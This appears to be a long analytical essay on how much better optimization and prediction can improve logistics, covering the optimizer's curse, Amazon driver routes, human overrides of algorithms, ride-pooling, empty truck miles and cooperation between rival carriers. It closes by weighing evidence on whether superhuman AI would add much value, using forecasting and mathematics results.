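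Suppose ten vans served nine customers each, on planned routes totalling 560 km, which is 3.7% longer than the plan the solver proved optimal. Each van would be overloaded on only about 5% of days, so the actual average would be about 570 km. In practice, the solver's plan is more than 10% longer than that. Closing a 0.1% optimality gap in the solver's plan would save half a kilometre.

Uncertain travel times cause similar trouble. A van that would reach a shop exactly at closing time in average traffic will be late about half the time.

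Other errors come from rules and goals that nobody wrote down. A driver may be unable to park near a school at 3 p.m., or may find the first parcel behind forty others. In the Irish electricity tests, keeping consumers' costs low was one such goal.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when cost estimates are right on average, a decision maker who picks the plan with the lowest estimate should expect it to cost more than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens because picking the lowest estimate favors plans whose costs were underestimated.

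Suppose ten plans would each really cost 100, but the company has only estimates, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost, so the chosen plan appears to cost

100 − 1.54 × 2 ≈ 96.9

The company expects to save about 3 and saves nothing. Comparing more plans widens the gap between expected and actual savings. With 1,000 plans of the same kind, the best one would appear to cost about 93.5 but would still cost 100.

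This happens even when the plans' true costs differ. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, restated here for costs. The chosen plan has the lowest estimate, so its estimate is no higher than that of the truly cheapest plan. The cheapest plan's estimate equals its true cost on average, and that cost is no higher than the chosen plan's true cost. On average, then, the chosen plan's estimate can't be above its true cost, and is usually below it.

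The disappointment shrinks when the options are easier to tell apart. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. If they are spaced three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding a mistake in their simulation.

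Errors that all the plans share do less harm. If fuel costs more than expected, every plan costs more, and the cheapest may well still be the cheapest. Good routes through the same area use many of the same roads and so share some of their errors, which means an example with independent errors probably exaggerates the curse for delivery routes.

### More search or better estimates

Search gained nothing in the example because the plans all cost the same. Now suppose that their true costs vary around 100 with a standard deviation s, while the estimates have errors with a standard deviation e. If the best of n random draws is on average d standard deviations from the mean, choosing the plan with the lowest estimate gives

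apparent saving = d × √(s² + e²)

true saving = d × s² / √(s² + e²)

Only a fraction s² / (s² + e²) of the apparent saving is real. With s = 1 and e = 2, that is one fifth. The table shows the average savings under the same assumptions of normal distributions and independent errors.

| Plans compared | Apparent saving, e = 2 | True saving, e = 2 | True saving, e = 1 | True saving, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
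| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

For a company that compares 1,000 plans, halving the error helps slightly more than increasing the number of plans to a million. Comparing ten plans with perfect estimates is also better than comparing 1,000 with an error of 2.

The gain from a more intelligent planner therefore depends on what it uses its intelligence for. When a solver is already within 0.1% of the optimum, further search may save almost nothing, while better predictions of travel times or demand could still save several per cent.

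The opposite holds when the plans differ much more than the estimates err. With s = 10 and e = 1, perfect estimates would increase the true saving by only 0.5%, so the company should keep searching. A factory that uses a crude dispatching rule may well be in this position.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat estimates sceptically by combining them with what the company expected beforehand. With s = 1 and e = 2, a plan that looks 5 cheaper than average is probably only about 1 cheaper. This corrects the promised saving, but it can change the choice of plan only if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose plan A looks 3 cheaper than average with an error of 1, and plan B looks 4 cheaper with an error of 3. If s = 1, the expected true savings are 1.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A is the better choice. Ben-Haim notes that the probabilities this calculation needs are hard to know.

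### What Amazon's drivers did differently

Amazon's drivers often depart from the routes its software gives them. In 2021 Amazon and MIT ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, where teams tried to predict the order in which drivers would visit their stops. According to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), the data cover 9,184 routes that drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas.

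Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the contest and their winning entry in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. Teams received 6,112 routes to learn from, averaging 148 stops each, and the organizers kept the other 3,072 for scoring. The data included estimated travel times between all the stops on a route, delivery deadlines, and a label for the small zone around each stop.

Cook and colleagues computed optimal tours for 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated as high quality and on which the drivers delivered every parcel at the first attempt. Their heuristic came within 0.004% of the optimum on average after one second on a laptop. Yet the drivers' tours were 12.9% longer than the optimal ones in estimated travel time, at 12,250 seconds against 10,853. The University of Waterloo's *Amazon Zone Sticker* points out that Amazon's researchers also know how to compute near-optimal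 tours, so the difference had to come from something other than weak search.

The contest scored each predicted tour by how much it differed from the driver's, combining the order of the stops with the travel times between them. A perfect match scored 0 and a random order about 0.92. Cook and colleagues improved their predictions by adding rules that they found in the drivers' routes:

| Tour on the 1,107 routes | Score |
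|---|---|
| Shortest tour | 0.070 |
| Shortest tour that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with the order of zones partly copied from a similar past route | 0.032 |
| The same, with patterns in the zone labels added | 0.020 |
| Shortest tour that follows the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

Finishing each zone before moving on made the tours 3.5% longer than the optimum. The patterns in the zone labels were simple. One driver visited zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D and then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. The last row of the table uses the driver's own order of zones, so it could not have been a contest entry, but it shows that this order accounts for most of the difference between the drivers' tours and the shortest ones.

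The winning entry scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, and the next two scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. Cook, Held and Helsgaun give the fifth-place score as 0.0484 in *Just Passing Through*. The organizers allowed 12 hours for learning from the data, enough to train a neural network, but the winners used only 109 seconds and no neural network.

Cook and colleagues caution that some of the habits their program learned may come from Amazon's planning software, because the drivers started from routes that Amazon had computed and never published. The contest also scored routes on how closely they matched the drivers'. A matching route may be better than the shortest one because it makes parking and finding parcels easier, but the contest didn't test this.

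### Couriers who prefer the nearest stop

Drivers don't always know better. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 1.4 million parcel deliveries made in Shanghai over six months. They trained a model to predict travel times, used it to compute the quickest route for each courier, and compared that route with the one the courier took.

The typical courier's route took 54% longer than the quickest one, according to the model's predictions. Couriers preferred nearby stops, much like the nearest-neighbour rule, even when a longer move would have saved time later. This preference was stronger in rush hour and when many parcels were left. Departing from the computed route slowed inexperienced couriers more than experienced ones.

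The couriers' real travel times were typically 51% longer than the model predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that the couriers had no better information about traffic, since avoiding traffic that the model missed should have made their times shorter than predicted. But the gap also means that the predictions were far too low, so nobody knows how long the "quickest" routes would really have taken. Finding out would require a randomized test, which the study didn't include.

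### When people overrule the software

Several companies have run such tests on other decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a test at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's algorithm suggested that stores stop stocking products that sold badly, and its buyers rejected more than half of these suggestions. The researchers assigned stores at random to two groups, and for 12 months the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in one group and ignored them in the other.

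Letting the buyers overrule the algorithm reduced profits by 5.77% overall, but raised them by more than 23% for products new to the market. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the researchers think this is because new products have no sales history for an algorithm to use, while buyers hear from suppliers how those products are selling elsewhere. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are not new.

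In a later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let buyers at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecasts but left the stocking decisions to the algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher than with no human changes. Only 521 of the 17,476 products listed in the web appendix were in their growth stage, so new products alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

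So buyers lost money when they overruled decisions and made money when they corrected forecasts. We would expect this if people's advantage is in knowing things the data leave out, rather than in working out what to do about them. But this compares only two experiments, which may have differed in other ways. People's forecasts are also often no better than the software's. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that human changes typically helped for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely than lowering it to make it worse.

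Results from other kinds of work are also mixed. At the fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set discounts and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested these overrides on 650,000 products and found that blocking all of them reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profit. The effects of overrides varied widely. Those that a simple prediction rule rated highly raised profits, and in a smaller experiment, blocking those with low ratings also raised profits. Zalando's managers follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

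In Peru's environmental enforcement agency, an algorithm did worse than managers at assigning cases to analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 points.

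A company can also include workers' behaviour in its model. Packers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had found a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were too hard to follow exactly. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* describes an algorithm that predicts when a packer is likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instructions in advance. In a randomized test, this cut packing time by 4.5% for the packages it targeted. The new instructions called for larger boxes than the original algorithm, which aimed to fill boxes as tightly as possible, but they saved time because they were based on a more realistic model of the packers.

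### Orders that arrive during the day

In *dynamic routing*, new orders come in after the first vans have left. A planner can find the best routes for all the orders so far and still make a bad decision, because the best decision depends on orders that haven't come in yet.

Suppose a parcel for a village comes in at 9 a.m. and has to arrive by early afternoon. The round trip is 40 km. A second parcel for the same village may come in by 11 a.m., and if the van has already left, it will need another 40 km trip. Waiting until 11 avoids that risk but disrupts other work, at a cost equal to 10 km of driving. If the chance of a second parcel is p, the expected costs are:

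- 40 + 40p for leaving now
- 50 for waiting

Waiting is better if p is above 25%. If p is really 50% but the company thinks it is 10%, the van leaves at once and the average cost is 60 instead of 50. A better route-finding algorithm can't help, since there is only one place to go.

The 2022 EURO Meets NeurIPS Vehicle Routing Competition had a dynamic track built around this choice. Orders arrived in batches through the day, and after each batch the programs had to decide which orders to send out and which to hold back. The winners, Baty, Jungel and colleagues, trained a neural network to anticipate later orders by giving each waiting order a "prize" for delivering it now. A version of hybrid genetic search, which was already very good at routing, then chose the orders and routes that best balanced prizes against driving. During training, the team adjusted the network to bring these choices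 closer to the best ones in hindsight, when all of the day's orders were known.

Lan, Wouda and colleagues later developed a method that anticipates orders without a neural network. It generates many possible sets of future orders and plans the rest of the day for each. It sends an order out now if enough of those plans call for that, and holds it back if enough of them call for waiting.

### What nobody can forecast

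Returns to better prediction also diminish, because some of the variation in demand is random. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units of a product a week to customers who decide independently. Weekly sales then have a standard deviation of about 10 units. A forecaster who knew the average exactly would still be wrong by about 8 units a week on average.

If the shop's current forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, and it keeps two standard deviations of spare stock in case demand is high, it holds 40 spare units. The best possible forecaster could reduce this to 20. More intelligence could not reduce it further without new information about individual customers.

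Slow-selling products are much harder to forecast. The car-parts retailer sold its stock only about once a year. If a store sells one unit of a part a year on average, and breakdowns are independent, it will sell none in 37% of years and more than one in 26%. Even if the store knows the average exactly, it can't predict which kind of year is coming.

How much of the variation in sales is random depends on what the forecaster can find out. A local garage's appointment book would reveal some of next week's sales, so a planner who asked for it could forecast better than one who only analysed past sales more cleverly. How close human forecasters already are to the limit of forecast accuracy probably differs between products.

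The village delivery has the same kind of limit. With a 50% chance of a second parcel, a planner who knows only the odds will wait, at a cost of 50 every time. A planner who knew in advance whether the parcel was coming would wait only when it was, at an average cost of 45. If the customer hasn't yet decided whether to order, no planner can achieve that 10% saving.

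## Larger gains from changing the problem

A carrier hauls one full load a day 100 miles from A to B and drives back empty. A rival hauls one full load a day from B to A and also drives back empty. Each truck covers 200 miles a day, and neither carrier can drive fewer miles with the customers it has, so both plans have an optimality gap of zero.

If the carriers pool their loads, one truck can take the first load to B and bring the second back. The total distance falls from 400 miles to 200. Neither carrier could have found this saving by searching harder for routes, because the other's load was not part of its problem.

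Pooling still allows the two separate plans, along with many others. In general, if a new set of allowed plans includes all the old ones, then

lowest cost in the new set ≤ lowest cost in the old set

Adding choices can therefore lower the optimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. It stays unchanged if both carriers haul from A to B, since neither truck then has anything to bring back. This rule applies only to the optimum, and a heuristic can return a worse plan than before because the larger problem is harder to search.

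The gain also depends on the remaining restrictions. Suppose both loads have to leave at 8 a.m. and both drivers have to sleep at home. One truck can no longer carry both loads, and if each truck delivers its own load and returns empty, the total is 400 miles. If the trucks instead meet halfway, swap trailers and turn round, each drives 100 miles, always with a load, and the total is 200 again. This works only if each truck can pull the other's trailer.

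### Planning stock and deliveries together

The smallest change is to combine decisions that companies used to make one after another. *The inventory routing problem* (2016) describes the traditional arrangement, in which customers decided when to reorder and the supplier then planned deliveries around those orders. Suppose two neighbouring shops are 50 km from a warehouse, and one orders for Monday and the other for Wednesday. Even by the shortest route, the supplier drives 100 km each time. If it could supply both shops on Monday, one trip would be enough, and the second shop would store a few extra goods for two days.

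*The value of integrated planning for production, inventory, and routing decisions* (Hrabec, Hvattum and Hoff, 2022) combined the results of earlier studies that compared separate and joint planning. Joint planning cut costs by an average of 11.1% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 15.6%). Average savings in individual studies ranged from 2.3% to 28%.

The baseline planned each stage separately, fixing production first, then stock, then deliveries, and never revising an earlier decision. A company whose departments talk to each other has probably already made part of the saving. Most of the test instances were randomly generated, and every study assumed that the planner knew demand in advance. The few tests on real companies' data showed savings of 4% to 12%.

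Better search became valuable again once the problem grew to include planning stock as well as routes. On one set of 90 instances, a 2005 heuristic for this joint problem saved 11.7%, and a 2009 heuristic saved 24.8%. A company whose delivery routes are already optimal could therefore still need a better optimizer after it starts planning stock and routes together.

### Sharing taxis in New York

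Taxis offer a larger change, because strangers can share a vehicle. Santi, Resta and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks*, tested this on over 150 million taxi trips made in Manhattan in 2011. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a point for every trip.
2. Link two points if one taxi could carry both passengers for part of the way without delaying either by more than a set limit.
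3. Choose pairs of linked trips, using each trip at most once, so that the total time saved is as large as possible.

Standard matching algorithms solve the last step exactly and quickly. Groups of three trips require a heuristic, and this method could not handle larger groups.

With a delay limit of five minutes and one minute to find a partner for each trip, pairing trips saved 32% of the time taxis spent carrying passengers. A dispatcher who knew every future trip would have saved 40%. When Santi and colleagues also counted empty driving, pairing saved about 24%, and perfect foresight, which even a superhuman dispatcher would lack, would have raised that only to about 30%.

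Carrying more passengers per vehicle could shrink the fleet further. *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment* (2017) reports that 3,000 four-seat cars or 2,000 ten-seat vehicles could serve 98% of New York's taxi demand. The ten-seat fleet would be 15% the size of the existing taxi fleet. Passengers would wait 2.8 minutes on average, and their trips would have an average delay of 3.5 minutes.

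A third study (Vazifeh et al., 2018) assumed that passengers wouldn't share rides. It linked two trips if the same taxi could serve one after the other, and used the links to decide where each taxi should go next. According to MIT News' *How many taxis does a city need?*, a real-time version of this method needed 30% fewer taxis. Costs wouldn't necessarily fall by 30%, because each remaining taxi would be busier.

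Results for Manhattan may not carry over to the rest of the city. *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services* criticizes an earlier estimate that 4,627 automated taxis would be enough. About 10% of trips start outside Manhattan's dense centre, and serving them requires long empty drives. The paper estimates that the whole city would need 8,100 automated taxis at peak times, still 40% fewer than the existing 13,437 taxis.

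### One dispatcher or several

All three Manhattan studies assume that one dispatcher controls the whole fleet. Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, estimated what happens when several companies divide the trips between them. In their model, a company needs

vehicles = A × trips + B

The first term is the number of busy vehicles. B is the number of idle vehicles held in reserve, spread around the city so that one is always near the next passenger. Every company needs its own reserve, so m companies together need A × trips + m × B vehicles.

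In simulations based on real taxi trips, each additional company increased the total number of vehicles needed by 2.5% in Manhattan, 8.5% in Singapore and 67% in Curitiba, Brazil. The effect is largest where trips are sparse. If two companies in Curitiba merged, they could serve the same passengers with 40% fewer vehicles (0.67 / 1.67). They wouldn't need a better dispatching method, because the simulation served passengers in the order they called.

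### Why passengers stopped sharing

Uber and Lyft began offering shared rides in 2014, so we can compare the simulations with what passengers did. *Decline of Ride-Splitting* (Pandey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that passengers in New York asked to share about 30% of ride-hailing trips in February 2019 but only 3% in January 2024.

The pandemic doesn't explain all of this, because requests to share had already fallen from 1.55 million a week to 0.55 million during 2019, while Uber was cutting its discounts. Those discounts had been as high as 50%, and the service had lost up to $1 million a week in San Francisco alone. *Case—Calyber* says that in the service's early days in that city, Uber reportedly found a partner for only 8% of the riders who asked to share, so the rest got cheap solo rides.

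Pandey and colleagues suggest that the service then got stuck at a low level. With fewer requests, good matches are rarer and detours longer, so even fewer people ask to share. Some passengers may also have asked to share because they expected to ride alone. In 2023, passengers made 65,879 requests for shared rides to JFK Airport from one neighbourhood next to it, and only 1,014 of them led to a match.

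The simulations used real trips but assumed that passengers would agree to share them. They show how many trips a dispatcher could combine, but they do not measure how many people would share at a price that covers the cost.

### Empty trucks

Trucks often drive empty to their next pickup. According to Burnham's *How artificial intelligence is transforming logistics*, American trucks are empty about 30% of the time, and Uber Freight, which matches loads with truckers, has used algorithms to reduce this to between 10% and 15%.

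That comparison is between a national average and one company's network, so it doesn't measure a reduction. The company's own measurements are also much higher. In *The journey to fuel efficiency*, Kayal and Frankiv used GPS data from Uber Freight's brokerage to estimate that 25% of miles were empty in the year to August 2023 and 22% in the following year.

The range of 10% to 15% matches a simulation in Uber Freight's *Can empty miles in freight be eliminated?* (2023) and may have come from it. The simulation assigned 80,000 trucks to about 200,000 real loads from one week in October 2022. Every six hours, a central planner matched trucks with loads in each of 133 regions and sent spare trucks to regions that would need them.

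| Estimate | Share of miles driven empty |
|---|---|
| Surveys of mostly medium and large fleets | about 15–16% |
| Uber Freight's estimate for all US truckload fleets | 35% |
| GPS estimate, 2022–23 | 25% |
| GPS estimate, 2023–24 | 22% |
| Simulation, planner sees all 200,000 loads | 12.5% |
| Simulation, planner sees 1% of the loads | 17.3% |
| Simulation, all loads but only 33,000 trucks | 14.7% |

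If a fraction e of all miles are empty, then

total miles = loaded miles / (1 − e)

Going from 35% to 12.5% would therefore cut total driving by 26% for the same deliveries. The measured change from 25% to 22% is equivalent to a cut of 3.8%. (The GPS method ignores trips with ten or fewer empty miles, so its estimates may be too high.)

The estimated savings depend heavily on the baseline share of miles driven empty. The 35% figure comes from a rough calculation that compares the loads trucks carry with the total distance they drive. If the true share is about 16%, as the surveys suggest, the simulated network would save only 4% of total miles. Uber Freight argues that the surveys miss small carriers, which probably drive empty more often.

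The simulation also leaves out legally required rest stops and drivers' need to go home. Even without these limits, at least 10% of miles are empty in every version. More goods go into Miami than come out, so some trucks have to leave empty however well someone plans their trips.

Reducing empty miles depends on more than planning. Uber Freight offers truckers bundles of loads that fit together, but truckers book only 3% of its brokerage loads that way. In an industry survey reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, the share of miles driven empty rose to 16.7% in 2024, during a slump in demand for freight. The slump continued in 2025 and led to more empty miles.

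### Dividing the savings between rivals

Pooling usually requires competitors to agree. *Optimization models for fair horizontal collaboration in demand-responsive transportation* (2021) gives an example with two shared-taxi companies in Paris. Serving all their customers together cuts total driving time by 11.5%, from 98.85 minutes to 87.5. If, for fairness, each company has to keep the same number of customers as before, the saving is still 10.7%. *Horizontal collaboration in the freight transport sector* cites a report that two large shippers could save 19% of their transport costs by working together.

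Splitting the savings can be harder than finding the routes. Suppose carrier X hauls from A to B, while Y and Z both haul from B to A. Working separately, they drive 600 miles in total. X can share a round trip with either Y or Z, but not both, so cooperating cuts the total to 400 miles and saves 200.

One common way to divide a saving is the *Shapley value*, which averages what each partner adds over every order in which the partners could join. It gives X the value of 133 miles and the other two 33 each. X may well refuse this split, because Y and Z both need X and can undercut each other until X keeps almost the whole saving.

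Under such methods, the partners must first work out the total saving, which may mean showing their customers and costs to a rival. *Collaborative electric vehicle routing with meet points* (2023) adds that sharing profits in this way may break competition law. Carriers can also trade individual loads by auction, one of the approaches reviewed in *Collaborative vehicle routing* (Gansterer and Hartl, 2018).

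### Containers and driverless trucks

New technology can make a plan cheaper even when it looks worse by the old measure. Vernon points out in *AI's Impact on the Physical World* that skilled dockworkers could probably fit more into a ship by packing loose cargo than by stacking containers, which are heavy and waste space. Containers replaced loose cargo because they made loading and unloading much faster.

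Suppose a ship spends seven days loading, seven at sea and seven unloading. With containers, it carries 10% less but needs only one day at each end. A voyage then takes 9 days instead of 21, and the ship moves 2.1 times as much cargo per day. If the ship was already nearly full, even perfect packing of loose cargo could not have matched that gain.

Railways had carried goods in large boxes for decades before 1956, when the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers by ship from New Jersey to Texas. Shippers then needed standard container sizes, new cranes and rebuilt ports, and dockworkers' unions had to accept far fewer jobs.

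Driverless electric trucks could bring a similar change, though this is still a projection. A driver costs about as much in a van with 500 pounds of parcels as in a truck with 30 tons of freight, so companies combine small shipments to spread that cost. Vernon expects that without drivers, prices for shipments too small to fill a truck could fall by 80 to 90%. In one case, a pallet cost $376 to ship about 450 miles, and a small driverless vehicle could carry it for $45 at 10 cents a mile. But the estimate of 10 to 15 cents a mile relies partly on Tesla's cost targets for its robotaxi, and nobody has yet built Vernon's pallet carrier.

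Cheap vehicles would also make good routes less important. In the earlier example with four shops, the best plan covered 36 km and four separate trips covered 56 km in total. If driving became more than 36% cheaper per kilometre, four separate trips with the new vehicles would cost less than the best plan with the old ones.

The simulation of American trucking gives a similar result. A fleet of 33,000 driverless trucks could do the work of 80,000 ordinary ones because each truck would run for more hours. Uber Freight calculates that the smaller fleet would be cheaper, since the savings on trucks and parking would exceed the cost of its extra empty miles. A planner who only minimized empty miles would therefore choose the more expensive fleet.

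### How much credit does intelligence deserve?

Carlo Ratti, who coordinated the 2018 taxi study, told MIT News that cities can tackle traffic problems "not necessarily with more physical infrastructure but with more intelligence". If he is right, the small gaps on routing benchmarks are a poor guide to how much a more intelligent planner could save, because the large savings come from changing the problem.

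However, several of these ideas were obvious long before anyone could use them. Santi and colleagues trace carpooling back to the oil crisis of the 1970s, and truckers know that an empty return trip is a waste. To use these ideas, people needed phones that report their location, ports with the right cranes, or rivals willing to trust each other. Some obstacles would remain for any planner. More goods would still go into Miami than come out, and many people would rather not share a car with a stranger.

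The reply is that much of the work of removing obstacles is also cognitive. Someone has to design the crane, write a contract that both carriers will sign, and find a discount that attracts passengers without losing money. Routing benchmarks can't measure this work because they fix the customers, vehicles and rules in advance, so a plan that swapped trailers halfway would be invalid.

I find this reply convincing for contracts and engineering design, but it doesn't show that the work needs superhuman ability.

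Most adults can drive. The savings from driverless trucks would come from AI that drives cheaply and around the clock, not from AI that drives better than any person could.

Greater ability might matter more for timing. If people would have made a change anyway ten years later, a more intelligent designer deserves credit for only ten years of savings, or $2 billion for a change that saves $200 million a year. The credit would be smaller if the delay came from building ports or changing laws, which a better design may not speed up much.

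None of these studies compared how planners of different ability changed the same company's problem, so they can't show how much larger the savings would be with a more intelligent planner.

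## Does the evidence show that superhuman intelligence would add little?

The argument that superhuman AI would add little to most work has four steps:

1. On mature logistics tasks, present methods come within a few per cent of the optimum.
2. No planner can beat the optimum.
3. These tasks resemble most valuable tasks.
4. So superhuman optimization would add little in general.

The measurements support the first step, with some exceptions. The second step is true by definition, and the measurements give almost no support to the third. The fourth step requires an assumption missing from the list, which is that small gains on each task stay small when people combine the tasks, compete at them, or use AI to do far more of them.

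### What the small gaps establish

The best routing solver finds plans within about 0.1% of the best known ones on the largest standard benchmark, so a superhuman AI probably wouldn't find much shorter routes there. But companies don't always use the best method. General-purpose routing software can produce plans 4 to 7% worse than the best known ones, and a factory's dispatching rule can produce a schedule more than 30% worse than the best one.

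The best methods are also superhuman already. Nobody could plan routes for 10,000 customers by hand and get within 0.1% of the best known plan. That gap is between a superhuman optimizer and a perfect one, so it doesn't measure what superhuman planning is worth. If a human dispatcher's routes are 15% longer than the optimum, software that comes within 0.1% of the optimum cuts the distance by 13%, and a perfect planner could cut only another 0.1%. A prediction made before computers that superhuman planning would add little would have been wrong about this dispatcher.

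Supporters of the argument can reply that narrow software already provides those gains, which leaves little for a general superintelligence to add. This is correct for routing with a good solver.

The second step holds only while the customers, vehicles, rules and data stay fixed. Two carriers that pool their loads face a different problem with a lower optimum, and better forecasts can cut real costs even when the old plan was optimal for the data it used.

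### The case for a general ceiling

Supporters also have an argument that doesn't rely on delivery routes. François Chollet thinks of intelligence as a ratio, roughly how much ability a mind gets out of the information and other resources it has. Such a ratio has a maximum. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, Chollet compares raising the ratio to "making the ball rounder" rather than "making the tower taller". Once the ball is nearly round, more work hardly changes it. Chollet grants that smart people are not quite at the limit and that machines will have more speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of those advantages by using tools.

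The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that in many fields trained people are already close to the *irreducible error*, the error that remains in any forecast because the event is partly random. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where a machine can beat people by calculating faster. Medical researchers, for example, often lack facts and need experiments to get them.

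Chaos mathematically explains some of these limits. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, explains that in a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present becomes a huge error in predicting the future. If the error doubles every day, measuring the present 1,000 times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days. A more intelligent forecaster using the same instruments may not forecast any better.

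This argument is better than the one from routing because it gives a reason to expect small gains on tasks that nobody has measured. But we can't tell from it how far people are from the limit on any particular task.

A small improvement near the limit can also be worth a lot. Smith describes the mirrors that Zeiss makes for the most advanced chip-making machines. If one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. A mirror with bumps a thousand times higher would still look smooth but would be useless for making those chips.

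### Tasks that people can write down

To measure an optimality gap, researchers need a formula for the cost, a complete list of the rules, and a good lower bound or best known solution. The standard routing benchmarks have all three, but nobody has them for choosing a new product or running a hospital.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that most practical decisions involve too many interconnected criteria for anyone to reduce them to a formula. The exceptions are restricted decisions, including some in economics and engineering, where people can put numbers on things like cost, energy use and weight. Operations research mostly measures these exceptions. Researchers chose its benchmarks partly because the problems were easy to state and the answers easy to compare, so the gaps measured on them can't show what is typical of valuable work.

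A small gap is also partly the result of intelligence that people have already applied to the problem. On the classic vehicle routing instances, researchers took 45 years to reduce the average gap from 6.7%, with the 1964 savings rule, to 0.05%. A problem that few people have studied may still have a gap as large as vehicle routing had in 1964.

People have worked on medicine, law and management for even longer, as supporters can point out, but they learn less from effort when they can't see how well they did. A routing researcher can test an idea on 100 instances and have exact scores the next day. A manager who picks one strategy never finds out what the others would have earned, and may repeat the same mistake for years.

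AI systems also learn best when they get clear feedback on their performance. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that much recent progress in AI relied on training with automatically checkable answers, and that performance may level off where answers can't be checked this way. People may therefore be furthest from the optimum on the tasks that are hardest for AI to learn. How much superhuman AI could add on those tasks depends on whether it can learn from a few noisy examples, which routing benchmarks don't test.

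### A human record is not a lower bound

On a well-studied routing instance, a lower bound limits how much any plan could improve on the best known solution. For most human skills, we know the best that anyone has done so far but have no such bound, so that performance could be close to the optimum or very far from it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that humans levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins, and that the AI system AlphaFold then reached about 90%. Before AlphaFold, someone could easily have mistaken the human plateau for irreducible error.

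Long practice doesn't necessarily bring people close to the best possible performance either. People have practiced persuasion for as long as they have had language, yet *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts, including elite debaters, in typed conversations about policy issues.

Critics naturally pick cases where AI did much better than people, so these examples are not a random sample. They show that human performance can level off far below the limit, but they don't show how often this happens.

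### Mathematics and forecasting in 2026

Two kinds of work in which AI recently came close to human experts or passed them give very different answers.

AI has settled famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Noahpinion reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture was that if a system of polynomials passes a certain simple test, another system of polynomials can always undo it. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used AI to help understand the solution. *AI is not normal technology* reports that an OpenAI model also disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

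AI has gone so far beyond the best mathematicians that they cannot have been near the limit of what anyone could prove. The claim that valuable tasks leave little room for improvement is therefore false for mathematics. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because one correct proof is enough, a computer can check it, and failed attempts use little except computing time.

Forecasting looks more like what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares the best bots with professional forecasters. The professionals narrowly won its spring 2026 comparison, which covered 99 questions on subjects such as geopolitics, economics, elections and sport.

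In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on the institute's own benchmark. This was about a year earlier than the institute had projected, according to the figures in *AI is not normal technology*.

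Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters. The company, which provides their predictions to clients, says language models have not matched the superforecasters in this work, though it admits the sample is small.

Rough parity could mean that AI has reached a limit that people had already reached, or that it is just passing the human level as it improves. A comparison at one date isn't enough to determine which is true.

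In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves argues the opposite, citing a 2010 study he co-wrote. In that study, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports results and 6% less for film revenues.

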